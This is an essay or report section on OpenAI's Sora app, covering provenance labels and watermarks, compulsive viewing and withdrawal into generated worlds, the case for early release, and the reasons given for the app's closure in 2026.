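Overall, video still protected fairly well against false claims of fakery in 2021, and less clearly afterwards. All these experiments predate Sora 2, so they may underestimate what a liar could gain now by calling real footage fake. Such claims may also matter outside opinion polls. In Gabon in 2019, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup.

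### How provenance signals work and where they fail

When people can't tell by looking whether a video is real, information about its origin may help. At launch, every Sora video carried a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, a signed record inside the file. The generator calculates a short code from the contents of the video, combines it with a statement of where the video came from, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the record, and the check fails if someone has changed the video or the statement.

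To add a hidden watermark, the generator makes tiny changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching detector can read. Google puts one called SynthID in Veo 3's videos. Because the watermark is part of the picture or sound, it can survive when the file's metadata is lost.

OpenAI also kept internal tools that use images and sound to search for a match between a clip found elsewhere and Sora's output. These tools can work even if a copy carries no mark. OpenAI claimed that they traced videos to Sora "with high accuracy" but gave no error rate.

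A C2PA record helps a viewer only if the generator writes it, the platform keeps it when processing the upload, the app displays it, and the viewer notices and understands it. If each of these four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, all four would succeed in only 41 per cent of cases. A platform can keep viewers from seeing the record by making its own copy of the video without it, or by hiding it behind a menu. Labelling laws can put pressure on companies, but they can't make viewers look at the record.

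The visible watermark doesn't depend on the platform, but the pepper-spray clips show that it can fail at the last step. Only OpenAI could use its internal search tools to trace Sora videos, and its own chatbot, ChatGPT, missed nearly all the unmarked ones in NewsGuard's test. Gemini, by contrast, recognised all five pictures from Google's image generator that NewsGuard showed it without their visible marks.

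Even a perfect Sora label would not identify videos from other models. In the earlier example of 50 genuine clips and 45 fakes, if 27 of the fakes carry a mark that viewers see, 50 of the 68 remaining clips are genuine. That raises the genuine share from 53 to 74 per cent, but a viewer who trusts every unmarked clip will still mistake 18 fakes for real footage. These are likely to include the worst ones, because people who plan to deceive others have good reason to choose a model that adds no mark.

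Labelling fakes also does little to reduce doubt about genuine footage. The clips that unsettled people in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues were clearly labelled. Signing genuine footage is more promising, and some cameras and phones can already add a C2PA record when they film. A signature can't prove that nobody staged the scene, but it makes a false claim that the video is a deepfake much harder to sustain. However, signing helps only people who have the right equipment. If viewers come to expect a signature, a genuine video of a beating filmed on an old phone will look more suspicious than it does today.

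## Compulsive viewing, isolation and withdrawal into generated worlds

People can watch far too many AI-generated clips even when they know that every one is fake. In its announcement on the day it launched the Sora app, OpenAI listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" as concerns. The last term refers to feeds of low-quality AI content optimized through reinforcement learning (RL) to keep people watching.

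Compulsive viewing, isolation and withdrawal into generated worlds are different problems that need different evidence. Suppose Maya opens a generated-video app every night. If she means to watch for ten minutes but keeps staying for two hours, and can't stop even though she is exhausted at work, her use is compulsive. If she is content with her two hours but used to spend them with her brother, the app has replaced time with other people. If she comes to prefer a generated Lisbon to any place she could really visit, she is withdrawing from the real world. Any of these can happen without the others. A compulsive viewer may dislike the feed, and two friends could withdraw into a generated world together.

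The nearest official definition of compulsive use is the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder. It requires loss of control over playing, giving games priority over other interests, and continuing to play despite harm, normally for at least a year, so long hours alone don't qualify. The Sora app lasted less than seven months, so its users could hardly have met the usual one-year requirement.

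### How OpenAI designed the feed

OpenAI built the feed's ranking on its language models, so users could type what they wanted to see. By default, the feed heavily favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the system predicted the user would borrow ideas from. The app also periodically polled users about their wellbeing and offered to adjust the feed. OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent and had designed the app "to maximize creation, not consumption".

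What a feed is designed to maximise can change what people see. Suppose people watch one clip for 30 seconds, because they replay it, and one viewer in 100 makes a new version. They watch another for eight seconds, but five in 100 make a new version. A feed that maximises viewing time shows the first clip, and one that maximises the number of new versions shows the second.

OpenAI never published how much weight Sora's feed ranking gave to creation. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists possible signals including views, likes, comments, follower counts, the user's approximate location and, unless the user opted out, ChatGPT history. OpenAI excluded some material from the feed, including engagement bait and comparisons of people's appearance. The Decoder objected in *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app* that Sora still relied on short clips, quick feedback and heavy personalisation,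 like the platforms it was supposed to improve on.

Thomas Dimson, who worked on Instagram's early ranking system before joining the Sora team, described to Sequoia Capital how a feed goes wrong. Instagram originally showed posts in chronological order, so an account that posted 20 times a day buried a friend's single picture of a coffee. Ranking made the friend's picture easier to see, and in early tests it also led people to post more. Later, Instagram showed more content from strangers and, under pressure from advertising, favored anything that kept people scrolling.

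Sora had no advertising at launch. OpenAI's only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity, so it had little direct reason to prolong viewing. The team also tried to interrupt viewing. After someone had watched a few videos on one subject, the app might suggest making one. Rohan Sahai, the head of product, contrasted Sora with casinos that have no windows and never make visitors decide anything.

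Teenagers had additional limits. The launch announcement described a default cap on how many videos they could see in the feed each day, while OpenAI's safety page described a limit on continuous scrolling. A teenager can get round a scrolling limit, but not a daily cap, by taking a break. Parents could change the scrolling limits, switch off personalisation and control direct messages.

### What the early creation figures measure

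Sahai said the emphasis on creation was "working really well". Almost everyone who got past the invitation stage made a video on the first day. People made something on 70 per cent of their return visits, and 30 per cent of users posted to the feed.

These are high figures for a social app, but they don't measure wellbeing. Somebody who makes one clip and then scrolls for two hours counts as a creator. The early users had also sought invitations to a video generator, so they could be expected to try it. The 70 per cent figure excludes everyone who never came back.

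Making videos can become compulsive too. Each attempt produces a slightly unpredictable result, and trying again takes only a sentence. Dimson said he had made about 11,000 videos. Building the app was his job, so that total isn't a sign of a disorder, but a high rate of creation alone doesn't show whether someone has an absorbing hobby or a habit they would like to break.

### Altman's six-month test

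In *Sora 2*, the launch post on his blog, Altman proposed a much better measure, which was whether most users, looking back over six months, felt that using Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it could not fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any result. It announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, six days before the six months were up. Reece (2026) noticed the timing and approved of OpenAI's decision not to prolong the experiment. But the statement in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* gave focus and demand for computing power as the reasons, so the closure doesn't show that Sora failed the test.

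The survey result would have depended heavily on whom OpenAI asked. Suppose 1,000 people join and 80 are still using the app at the time of the survey. Sixty of those 80 feel better off, and the 920 who left notice no difference. Sora would pass with 75 per cent if OpenAI asked only current users, but fail with 6 per cent if it asked everyone who joined. A majority rule would also let an app pass if it slightly amused 60 people in 100 and seriously harmed five.

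Comparing life with Sora to life without it is also difficult, because users never see how their lives would have gone otherwise. The comparison depends on what their friends do, too. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Such a user could truthfully say that she is better off on the app than she would be if she alone left, and still wish that nobody had it.

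Altman also wrote in his post that if users really only wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do it. He said the company wanted people to think their time well spent but did not want to be paternalistic. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's new video generation tool Sora 2 is here* presented this as shrugging off responsibility. Respecting what people want is a reasonable policy for most viewers, but it works badly for compulsive ones, who want to keep watching in the moment but want to stop when they think about it.

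### Mowshowitz's case against the feed

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Sora 2 as a video generator but objected to building a social network around it. He thinks any automatic feed of short videos is much worse for people than television or videos they pick themselves. He also thinks replacing human-made clips with AI ones would make the feed even worse, given enough optimisation for engagement. A generator can produce endless variations on whatever last held viewers' attention, whereas an ordinary feed can only show the variations that people have filmed.

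He also doubted that OpenAI's promises would last. He argued that no company has a good training signal for whether users will be satisfied in six months, because the product will have changed by then, so companies fall back on what they can measure this week. He expected OpenAI to bury any survey that went badly and stop running them. He credited OpenAI with letting users instruct the feed, which Facebook, Instagram and TikTok did not, but complained that the instructions seemed to last only one session.

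Altman later came close to conceding the point about incentives. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) quotes him on an abandoned plan to put Sora into ChatGPT. He said the incentives would have pushed OpenAI into "a bunch of decisions to win" that it preferred not to make.

Mowshowitz quotes a reply from roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who called the alarm about short video a moral panic. Roon accepted that video is bad for public life compared with text, but wasn't sure that short clips were much worse than being glued to a television, or that AI slop was worse than the human kind. Mowshowitz agreed that it was a moral panic, but answered that some panics are right and that the one about television is the best example. Critics had warned that television would cause violence, make viewers passive and dull, displace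 other activities, and let advertisers manipulate children. He thinks they were wrong about violence and basically right about the rest.

Economists have tested parts of this with natural experiments, and the results are mixed. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared American cities that got television at different times. They found that extra years of television before starting school did not lower children's later test scores, and may have raised them slightly. Benjamin Olken studied Indonesian villages where mountains blocked some signals. He found that people in villages with better reception watched more television and took part in fewer social activities. Television therefore seems to have displaced social life, as critics claimed, without making children duller, at least as measured by test scores.

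Mowshowitz's answer is therefore an effective reply to anyone who dismisses a worry merely because people have had similar worries before. It is much weaker as evidence that AI video is harmful, and he admits that nobody has a controlled comparison that measures short video's overall effect on people's lives.

### How many people kept watching

Mowshowitz also correctly predicted that the novelty would wear off. The market-research firm Appfigures estimated that monthly downloads of Sora rose from 2.5 million in October 2025 to 3.2 million in November, then fell to 1.2 million in January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*.

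Most people who installed Sora soon stopped opening it. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a review for the investment firm a16z (Moore and Moore, 2025), cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that fewer than 8 per cent were still using the app after 30 days. The best consumer apps keep more than 30 per cent. If the people who stayed made something on 70 per cent of their visits, at most five or six of every 100 new users would be making something on day 30.

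Estimates of the total audience vary. Moore and Moore put downloads above 12 million by mid-December, but the Appfigures numbers add up to only 8.4 million for all of 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report that users peaked at about one million and then fell to about 500,000. Bloomberg News' *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives 4.7 million monthly users in March 2026. The Journal's figures are probably lower because they cover a period shorter than a month, which would leave out many people who open the app only occasionally.

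Sora users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on it, compared with 90 on TikTok, according to Sensor Tower figures in the Financial Times' *OpenAI hopes the Disney deal boosts Sora*. This is decent evidence against the fear that a feed of only AI video would be irresistible, but it doesn't rule out a compulsive minority. If 5 per cent of users watched for three hours a day and everyone else averaged about four minutes, the overall average would still be 13.

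Meta launched its competing feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app shortly before Sora came out. Perez (2025), in *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'*, reported that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks. Moore and Moore put the number at 4.2 million by mid-December, with the growth mainly outside the United States. These figures include people who opened the app only to talk to Meta's chatbot, so the audience for Vibes may have been much smaller. Meta tested a separate Vibes app in February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026).

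The analyst Ben Thompson initially preferred Vibes to Sora because he thought most people want to watch things rather than make them. In Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he conceded that Sora had done better in the first week's app charts and that he had underestimated the appeal of clips featuring people the viewer knows. Sora's later decline suggests that this appeal was brief.

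The fate of AI-only apps may be a poor guide to AI video in general, because most people see it alongside other videos. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot* found that four of the top ten YouTube channels by subscribers in the summer of 2025 consisted entirely of AI-generated videos. Roon had similarly argued that an AI-only feed is a worse product than one that mixes AI and other videos. If so, the risk of compulsive viewing is greater on TikTok and YouTube, which already have the audience.

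### What studies show about compulsive viewing

There seems to be no controlled or long-term study of how AI video feeds affect users' wellbeing, or of the psychological effects of interactive world models. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which labelled AI clips made people doubt later videos, lasted one session and didn't measure compulsion. Other research examines the content itself or how people discuss it. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) examines how Sora 2 portrays depressed people, not how viewers feel afterwards. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) studies how ordinary people talk about slop. It suggests that slop may meet needs such as escapism and social connection, and that fast cuts and bright colours may make it hard to look away from, but it tests neither idea.

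*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* gives a more favourable picture of Sora's audience. Users often reviewed the videos, praising the way a bottle splashed or pointing out details that looked unrealistic. They were much more engaged than critics had feared. However, the study looked at what people wrote, so it probably underrepresents passive viewers, who don't write much.

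Researchers have studied ordinary short video much more. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (2025), by Lan Nguyen and colleagues, pooled 71 studies with nearly 100,000 participants. Heavier use correlated with poorer mental health (−0.21 on average) and with poorer performance on cognitive measures such as attention and self-control (−0.34). Even if the whole link were causal, short video would account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people in mental health and 12 per cent in cognition (the squares of those correlations).

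Most of the studies linking short videos to anxiety measured viewing and symptoms at the same time, so they can't tell whether the videos made people anxious or anxious people watched more videos. The choice of measure can also inflate the link. *Association between problematic TikTok use and mental health* (Galanis, Katsiroumpa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of problematic use, which questionnaires usually identify partly by distress and loss of control. People who score high on such a questionnaire are likely to score high on an anxiety scale too. The evidence about young people is also recent. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) was the first review to consider short video separately from other media when examining effects on attention, memory and emotional wellbeing in people aged 25 and under.

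Some explanations for compulsive viewing should also apply to AI clips. *Reels to Remembrance* points to the videos' short length, which makes it easy to watch many in a row, and to recommendations based on each person's viewing history. Sora had both features, but people spent far less time watching its clips than TikTok's, so these features alone are not enough to keep people watching for that long.

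While OpenAI was building Sora, Altman set out to learn how TikTok worked. "I made myself get addicted to TikTok", he said on a podcast, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman says he got addicted to TikTok and deleted it* (2026) adds that ten minutes before bed became an hour, and then he spent three hours on the couch one Saturday afternoon. He knew the habit was bad for him even while he enjoyed it. He cut back to five or ten minutes a night and then deleted the app.

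In September 2026, Fortune reported that he likes to relax with five to ten minutes of short videos but considers the rush "dangerous" for children. One man's account proves little about other people, and he evidently managed to stop. But it illustrates why a poll taken during a session could mislead, since he was enjoying himself during the three hours that made him quit.

### Time with other people

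OpenAI hoped that Sora would bring people together. After its staff used the app for a week before the launch, the company reported that colleagues were making new friends through the characters feature. Dimson called it "strangely more social than a lot of social networks", because people could put each other into jokes and arguments. Mowshowitz, writing just after the launch, had seen no sign of people using it socially. He expected users to run out of friends' videos and end up watching strangers' videos, as had happened on Facebook and Instagram.

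The retention figures make his prediction plausible. If 20 of Maya's friends join and 8 per cent of them are still there after a month, she has one or two friends left to watch. Friends tend to stay or leave together, so a few groups will have kept a lively feed and most will have had none. OpenAI published no figures on how much of the feed came from people the viewer knew.

Whether watching video displaces time with friends depends on what people would otherwise have done. The best evidence comes from a 2018 experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. They also reported slightly higher wellbeing. An hour of scrolling therefore displaces some time with other people, but less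 than an hour.

The average Sora user spends 13 minutes a day on the app, which is too little to have displaced much time with other people, and many of those minutes probably replaced time on TikTok. Isolation is a more serious concern for heavy users and for teenagers, whose friends may be on their phones too.

### The experience machine

A person could be free of compulsion, see plenty of friends, and still prefer a generated world. It isn't obvious what would be wrong with that. The classic argument that something would be wrong comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience its user wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the body floats in a tank. Users choose their experiences in advance, and once inside they believe everything is really happening. Other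 people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others.

Nozick expected most of us to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 77 per cent said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would.

Most of Nozick's reasons do not depend on people's dislike of being fooled, so they also apply to Maya, who knows that her Lisbon is generated. He said that we want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. If Maya runs a café in the generated city, she does not actually serve anyone coffee. He also said that we want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Maya, by contrast, makes choices in an interactive world, so she may become more patient or quicker-witted, but it is harder to see how she could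 be generous to customers who, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.

He also said that the machine confines us to a reality no deeper than people can construct. Dimson offered something like a reply when he told Sequoia Capital that using these models is "a process of discovery", and that he most enjoys finding things nobody deliberately put there. A video model can surprise its makers, but if Maya finds a strange beetle on a generated hillside, she has learned about the model and its training footage, not about beetles.

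So a life in generated worlds may be worse than it feels, even if nobody is deceived. If that is right, Altman's test would miss the problem, because it relies on whether users feel that their lives are better, and a happy user of the experience machine would feel that way.

### Would people really choose reality?

Nozick's argument relies on our reluctance to plug into an experience machine, and Felipe De Brigard questioned what that reluctance shows. In a 2010 paper he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had lived their whole life inside such a machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing specific about their real life, 46 per cent preferred to stay. Half stayed when they were told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87 per cent when they were told that they were really a prisoner in a maximum-security jail.

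If people valued contact with reality above all, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave. De Brigard attributes this result to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's current situation. On this view, people refuse Nozick's machine largely because it would take them away from the life they know.

The result weakens Nozick's evidence but doesn't remove it. Just over half the students would give up everything familiar for a real life they knew nothing about, so they seem to have given some weight to reality. Those who chose to stay may have done so out of loyalty to friends and family inside the machine, which isn't a bias. A survey also can't show whether people's preferences are wise.

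De Brigard's finding is also a reason to worry about generated worlds. Nobody will ask Maya to choose between reality and a tank, but her time in generated worlds may grow by ten minutes each week without the change ever feeling important. After a few years she would be used to the generated world, and the same bias toward the familiar that makes people refuse Nozick's machine would keep her there.

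### Chalmers's defence of virtual worlds

David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that people can live good and meaningful lives in virtual worlds. He thinks Nozick's experience machine is a poor model of them, because its users follow a script they chose in advance, while people in a virtual world act freely and deal with the results. They usually know the world is virtual, and they can share it with others and form real friendships there. Chalmers holds that even the objects are real. A virtual sword, for example, is a pattern of data in a computer that affects other data and the people who use it.

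This is persuasive for an online game with thousands of players, but it fits current interactive world models less well. A game stores the sword and keeps it after everyone logs off. Genie 3 keeps no such record, so it is doubtful that Maya has a lasting tower to come back to, made of data or anything else. The friendships are also missing if everyone else in the scene is generated. When Google announced Genie 3, it listed interaction between several independent agents in a shared world as an unsolved research problem.

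Chalmers's defence and Nozick's objection can therefore both be right about different worlds. Whether a computer generates a world matters less than who else is in it and whether anything that happens there lasts. Two friends who meet in a generated bar have a real conversation, and their promises to each other still count the next day. A user who spends the evening with a generated barman gets much less of what Chalmers defends.

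### Ten-second clips and longer sessions

Compulsive viewing needs nothing more advanced than ten-second clips. A feed may be better at producing it than an interactive world, because watching takes no effort and each clip ends before the viewer gets bored. Either product could displace other activities, since that depends mainly on how many hours people spend using it.

Withdrawal in Nozick's sense hardly applies to clips. Maya can't do anything in one, and ten seconds later she is watching another on an unrelated subject. Someone might watch a stream of clips to avoid thinking about a bad job, as people do with television, but that is closer to distraction than to living somewhere else. For a generated world to compete with the real one, a user has to be able to act in it, see the consequences, and return to find it as she left it. It would also help if its inhabitants remembered her.

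The products available in late 2026 meet only some of these conditions. Runway's GWM Worlds 2 has no fixed end, but Genie 4 can sustain a world for only about a minute, which is too short for anyone to withdraw into it. Chatbots are a more immediate candidate for this kind of withdrawal because they can already hold long conversations and remember their users. In the debate that Mowshowitz reports, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, called short video "not nearly the final boss" and said he thought people's attachments to AI systems were a worse problem and growing faster.

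Google did not open Genie 4 to subscribers until November 2026, so long-term effects can't have appeared yet. When longer sessions arrive, hours of use will be a poor measure of withdrawal, since an architect might spend all day in a generated building for good reasons. A better sign would be people turning down invitations so they can return every day to the same generated place and characters.

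## The argument for releasing early so that society can adapt

In his launch post for OpenAI's Sora 2, Altman admitted to "some trepidation" and said he could imagine many ways of using the app for bullying. That autumn he and Bill Peebles argued that waiting would have been worse, because people need time to get used to realistic generated video. Under its general policy, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive systems as it builds them so that the company and the public can learn from each.

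### The argument step by step

Neither man set the argument out formally, but what they told a16z and Sequoia Capital comes to this:

1. Video models are becoming general simulators of the world, and such simulators will matter for AGI.
2. Society will soon have to live with what these models can do.
3. People and institutions adapt to a technology by encountering it, and hardly at all by hearing about it.
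4. Encountering a fairly weak system now does less harm than meeting a much stronger one unprepared.
5. A social app gives people the right kind of encounter.
6. OpenAI should therefore release the app now.

Altman granted that Sora "does not look like it's AGI-relevant" on the surface, but he was betting that really good world models would matter more to AGI than people expect.

He cited ChatGPT as evidence that exposure works. Before its release, he said, OpenAI would talk about AGI and people would answer that it wasn't happening or that they didn't care. Once they could try a chatbot, "all of a sudden they really cared". He wanted Sora to give society a similar taste of what was coming in video, which he thinks has more emotional force than text. Peebles likewise didn't want OpenAI to be "dropping bombshells on the world". He hoped people would start working out "the rules of the road"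 for a future in which digital copies of them do tasks.

### Preparing for deepfakes and preparing for digital copies

The argument covers two quite different futures, one in which anyone can make a convincing fake video of anyone else and one in which copies of people act on their behalf.

Someone who thinks video models will never simulate anything useful can still accept that society has to get used to them, because a fake confession needs a convincing face and voice rather than accurate physics. As Gizmodo noted, other companies had opened their video generators to the public before Sora 2 came out, so society would have faced deepfakes whatever OpenAI did.

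The argument that early release prepares people for digital copies does depend on a strong version of the claim that video models simulate the world. A copy that runs errands for its owner has to predict what the owner would decide and what would happen as a result, and the evidence so far is that copies do this poorly in unfamiliar situations. The Sora app also gave people little practice for living with digital copies. Users did learn what it is like to grant and withdraw permission to use their faces, and any rules for digital copies would need similar permissions. But they learned nothing about what to do when two copies agree to a deal that neither owner wanted. And if the agents that eventually act for people are language models that don't use video, practice with Sora will have prepared people for the wrong technology.

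### What the research needed

In its launch announcement for Sora, OpenAI said it expected systems with advanced world simulation to be critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world, and it called mastering training on large-scale video data a major milestone. If OpenAI is right, it has a good research reason to train Sora 2, but that isn't yet a reason to let people post clips of themselves to a feed.

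A feed could help research by bringing in money or data. But data on which clips people remix mostly shows what they find funny, while improving a simulator requires data on whether the motion is physically correct, such as how a ball bounces. A popular app also competes with research for chips. Altman told a16z that OpenAI almost always gives research priority when chips run short, but that it sometimes moves some of them from research to a new feature that goes viral. He also promised that Sora would take only a fraction of the company's computing power.

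Releasing a product may help the research behind it. Altman credits ChatGPT with helping OpenAI build better models, and The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* draws a direct link between deep research and successful products in the company's history. But when OpenAI closed the app, it said the simulation research would continue, so it evidently thought the research didn't need the feed.

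### Whether exposure prepares people

ChatGPT's release got people's attention, but that is only the first step in adapting. Adapting to generated video would mean viewers getting better at judging footage, newsrooms and courts checking it properly, and somebody writing workable rules.

Some viewers seem to get better at spotting generated video. Gizmodo's writer recalled after the closure that "slop detection became a new survival skill", and said that some bizarre early failures from OpenAI had helped. That is one journalist's experience, and the Sora app was an odd place to learn this because every video in it was generated. Users could be right every time by assuming that everything was fake. The players who improved in the study of fake speech had real recordings to compare with the fakes.

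People may instead learn to doubt everything. Suppose viewers recognise 60 per cent of fakes and 65 per cent of real clips before a release. If they recognise 75 per cent of both six months later, they have become better judges. If they recognise 80 per cent of fakes but only 45 per cent of real clips, their average is still 62.5 per cent and they have only become more suspicious. A company that measured only how many fakes people caught would count the second result as the greater success. The experiment by Wolf and colleagues suggests that this growth in suspicion is a real risk.

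Defenders of early release can argue that some extra doubt is healthy because people used to trust video too much. That is a fair point about viewers who believed everything they saw, but extra doubt does not help the victim of a real beating whose footage nobody accepts any more.

### Whether it is cheaper to start early

The case for exposing people to a weaker system first is a comparison of costs. Releasing early pays off if

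harm now < later harm without preparation − later harm with preparation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early release does 10 units of harm and cuts the later harm from 100 to 70. Altman would then be right, because the release prevents 20 more units of harm than it causes.

But Sora was only one of several video generators. If the others would have provided four-fifths of the preparation anyway, Sora contributed only 6 units, and its release did more harm than good. OpenAI can reply that people who wanted fakes could also have made them with other generators. If four-fifths of the harm would have happened anyway, Sora added only 2 units of harm, and its release was worthwhile.

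So it matters which of the two Sora added more of, and nobody has measured either. Its watermark and consent settings count in its favour. But the app was free, could produce a fake news clip in minutes, and came with a ready-made audience.

The comparison also assumes that lessons people learn from a weak system still apply to a strong one. Checking for melting hands stops working once models render hands correctly. The lesson that a video alone proves little should last, but it is also the one most likely to lead people to doubt all video.

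Sam Gregory of Witness objects that the uncertainty Sora made normal will outlast the app. Altman might well call the same change adaptation, and if people were going to lose trust in video anyway, Sora only made it happen sooner. Gregory's point that the uncertainty will last is harder to answer, because copies of Sora videos saved elsewhere remained after the app closed, while people lost the settings that let them control the use of their faces.

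### Why a social app?

The Sora team's account makes it doubtful that OpenAI chose a social app to prepare society. Thomas Dimson told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had tried many prototypes for social uses of AI, most of them "quite bad". While testing an image generator, staff began altering one another's pictures in long chains, and the team wanted to turn this into a product. Serious work on the app began around 4 July 2025, less than three months before launch. The characters feature was one idea on a list, and Dimson didn't expect it to work, but staff were soon making videos almost entirely of each other.

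This is a sensible way to find something people enjoy, but it would find the best way to teach them about deepfakes only by coincidence.

OpenAI had more cautious options. It could have published demonstrations and warnings, or given access only to journalists, courts and election officials, who most need to know what a fake can look like. Altman would presumably reply that OpenAI had talked about AGI for years and nobody listened until they could use something. Even if that is true, OpenAI could have let people make private videos of themselves and no one else, with no feed. Maya would still have had a vivid lesson in what the technology can do, because she would have watched herself accept a job she was never offered.

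The best argument for a wider release is that some problems appear only when the public uses a model. Within three weeks of launch, OpenAI had learned that people would use its model to mock Martin Luther King Jr. and that its protections for actors had gaps, and it changed its rules in response. But those problems were not hard to foresee, and most of the people harmed had no part in the decision to release the model.

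### Newport's suspicion

In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and attention, offered a simpler explanation for the app. He noted that Altman had recently compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test. Newport argued that a company that still believed its technology would soon run much of the economy would not be trying to make quick money from silly videos. He concluded that OpenAI had realised its models were not powerful enough to transform the world by themselves.

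He got some details wrong. He wrote that making videos required a paid ChatGPT plan and that OpenAI was selling advertisements against them, but the app was free and had no advertising at launch. His conclusion about OpenAI's technology also looks weaker now that its general-purpose models control robots. And a company that expects to build AGI needs enormous sums for data centres, so seeking revenue doesn't show that it has stopped expecting to build it.

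His suspicion about the motive is more plausible. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman compared OpenAI to an investor betting on a series of internal start-ups, and gave Sora as an example. A bad motive wouldn't make the argument for early release wrong, but it does change what to expect. An investor drops a start-up that loses its users, while someone preparing the public for deepfakes would have to continue the work or hand it to others.

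### How much access, and how soon

OpenAI and Google have released their video and world models in quite different ways.

| Model | First shown | Wider access | Who could use it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | Paying ChatGPT subscribers | 298 days |
| Genie 3 | 5 August 2025 | 29 January 2026 | Some paying subscribers in the United States | 177 days |
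| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | The same day | Invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada | None |
| Genie 4 | 27 October 2026 | 18 November 2026 | Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan | 22 days |

For almost ten months in 2024, the public could watch Sora's clips but not make any. This showed millions of people what was coming, with little opportunity for abuse. If people adapt by seeing what a model can do, this was a good way to prepare them. OpenAI may not have delayed the release out of caution, though, because the version it finally released was also much faster.

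Requiring invitations in 2025 limited who could make videos but hardly affected who saw them. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, the app passed a million downloads in less than five days, and the fake pepper-spray clips reached millions of viewers on other platforms within the app's first weeks.

Google offered its world generator to subscribers at a higher price and without a comparable public feed. This limits the harm, but it also means that few people learn what the technology can do, so anyone persuaded by Altman's argument should think Google too cautious. The comparison is rough, because a generated world that lasts a minute is a poor tool for deception, and Google released its ordinary video generator, Veo 3, more widely.

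### Why OpenAI closed Sora

On 24 March 2026 the Sora team posted a farewell to "Sora". The Decoder noticed that OpenAI then edited the post to refer only to the "Sora app". Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a company statement that covered both the app and the programming interface and cited growing demand for computing power.

OpenAI's executives said much the same. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told CNBC that "we just are facing a lack of compute", and that dropping video was "not a 'never'". Altman said "It's always about compute", and compared the decision to the period around GPT-3, when OpenAI closed projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate on language models. This time he wanted the chips and staff for a new generation of models and agents.

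Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, was blunter with staff. EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership* quotes her as saying, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." She wanted the company to get productivity right, especially for businesses. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* contrasts this with reports that OpenAI had told staff it was refocusing on robotics and other long-term work. Both accounts could be true if the chips went mainly to productivity tools and the Sora researchers went to robotics.

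Estimates of Sora's daily cost range from about $1 million, in Çelebi's *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* (2026), to $15 million, in *Why Sora failed* by the investment research firm Sacra. Sacra estimates that each ten-second clip cost about $1.30 and took 40 minutes of processor time. At that price, $15 million pays for 11.5 million clips a day, well above the almost seven million that Rohan Sahai reported in 2025, while $1 million pays for about 770,000. The lower figure may therefore describe the app after most of its users had left, and the higher one looks like an overestimate even for its busiest weeks.

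Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to add Sora video generation to ChatGPT* says that OpenAI charged developers $0.10 per second of video and at one point let app users make 30 free videos a day. If each video lasted ten seconds, a user could make $30 worth of video a day for free, at the developers' price.

The closure also ended a deal with Disney, announced in December 2025. Disney was to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, show selected Sora videos on Disney+, and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money was exchanged. The $1 billion would have covered Sora's costs for more than two and a half years on the lower estimate, or 67 days on the higher one. Altman said he had warned Disney's leaders in advance, while Çelebi reports that the company heard less than an hour before the public did, though both accounts may be true. Altman said in April that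 the two companies were still talking about working together.

### What the headlines added

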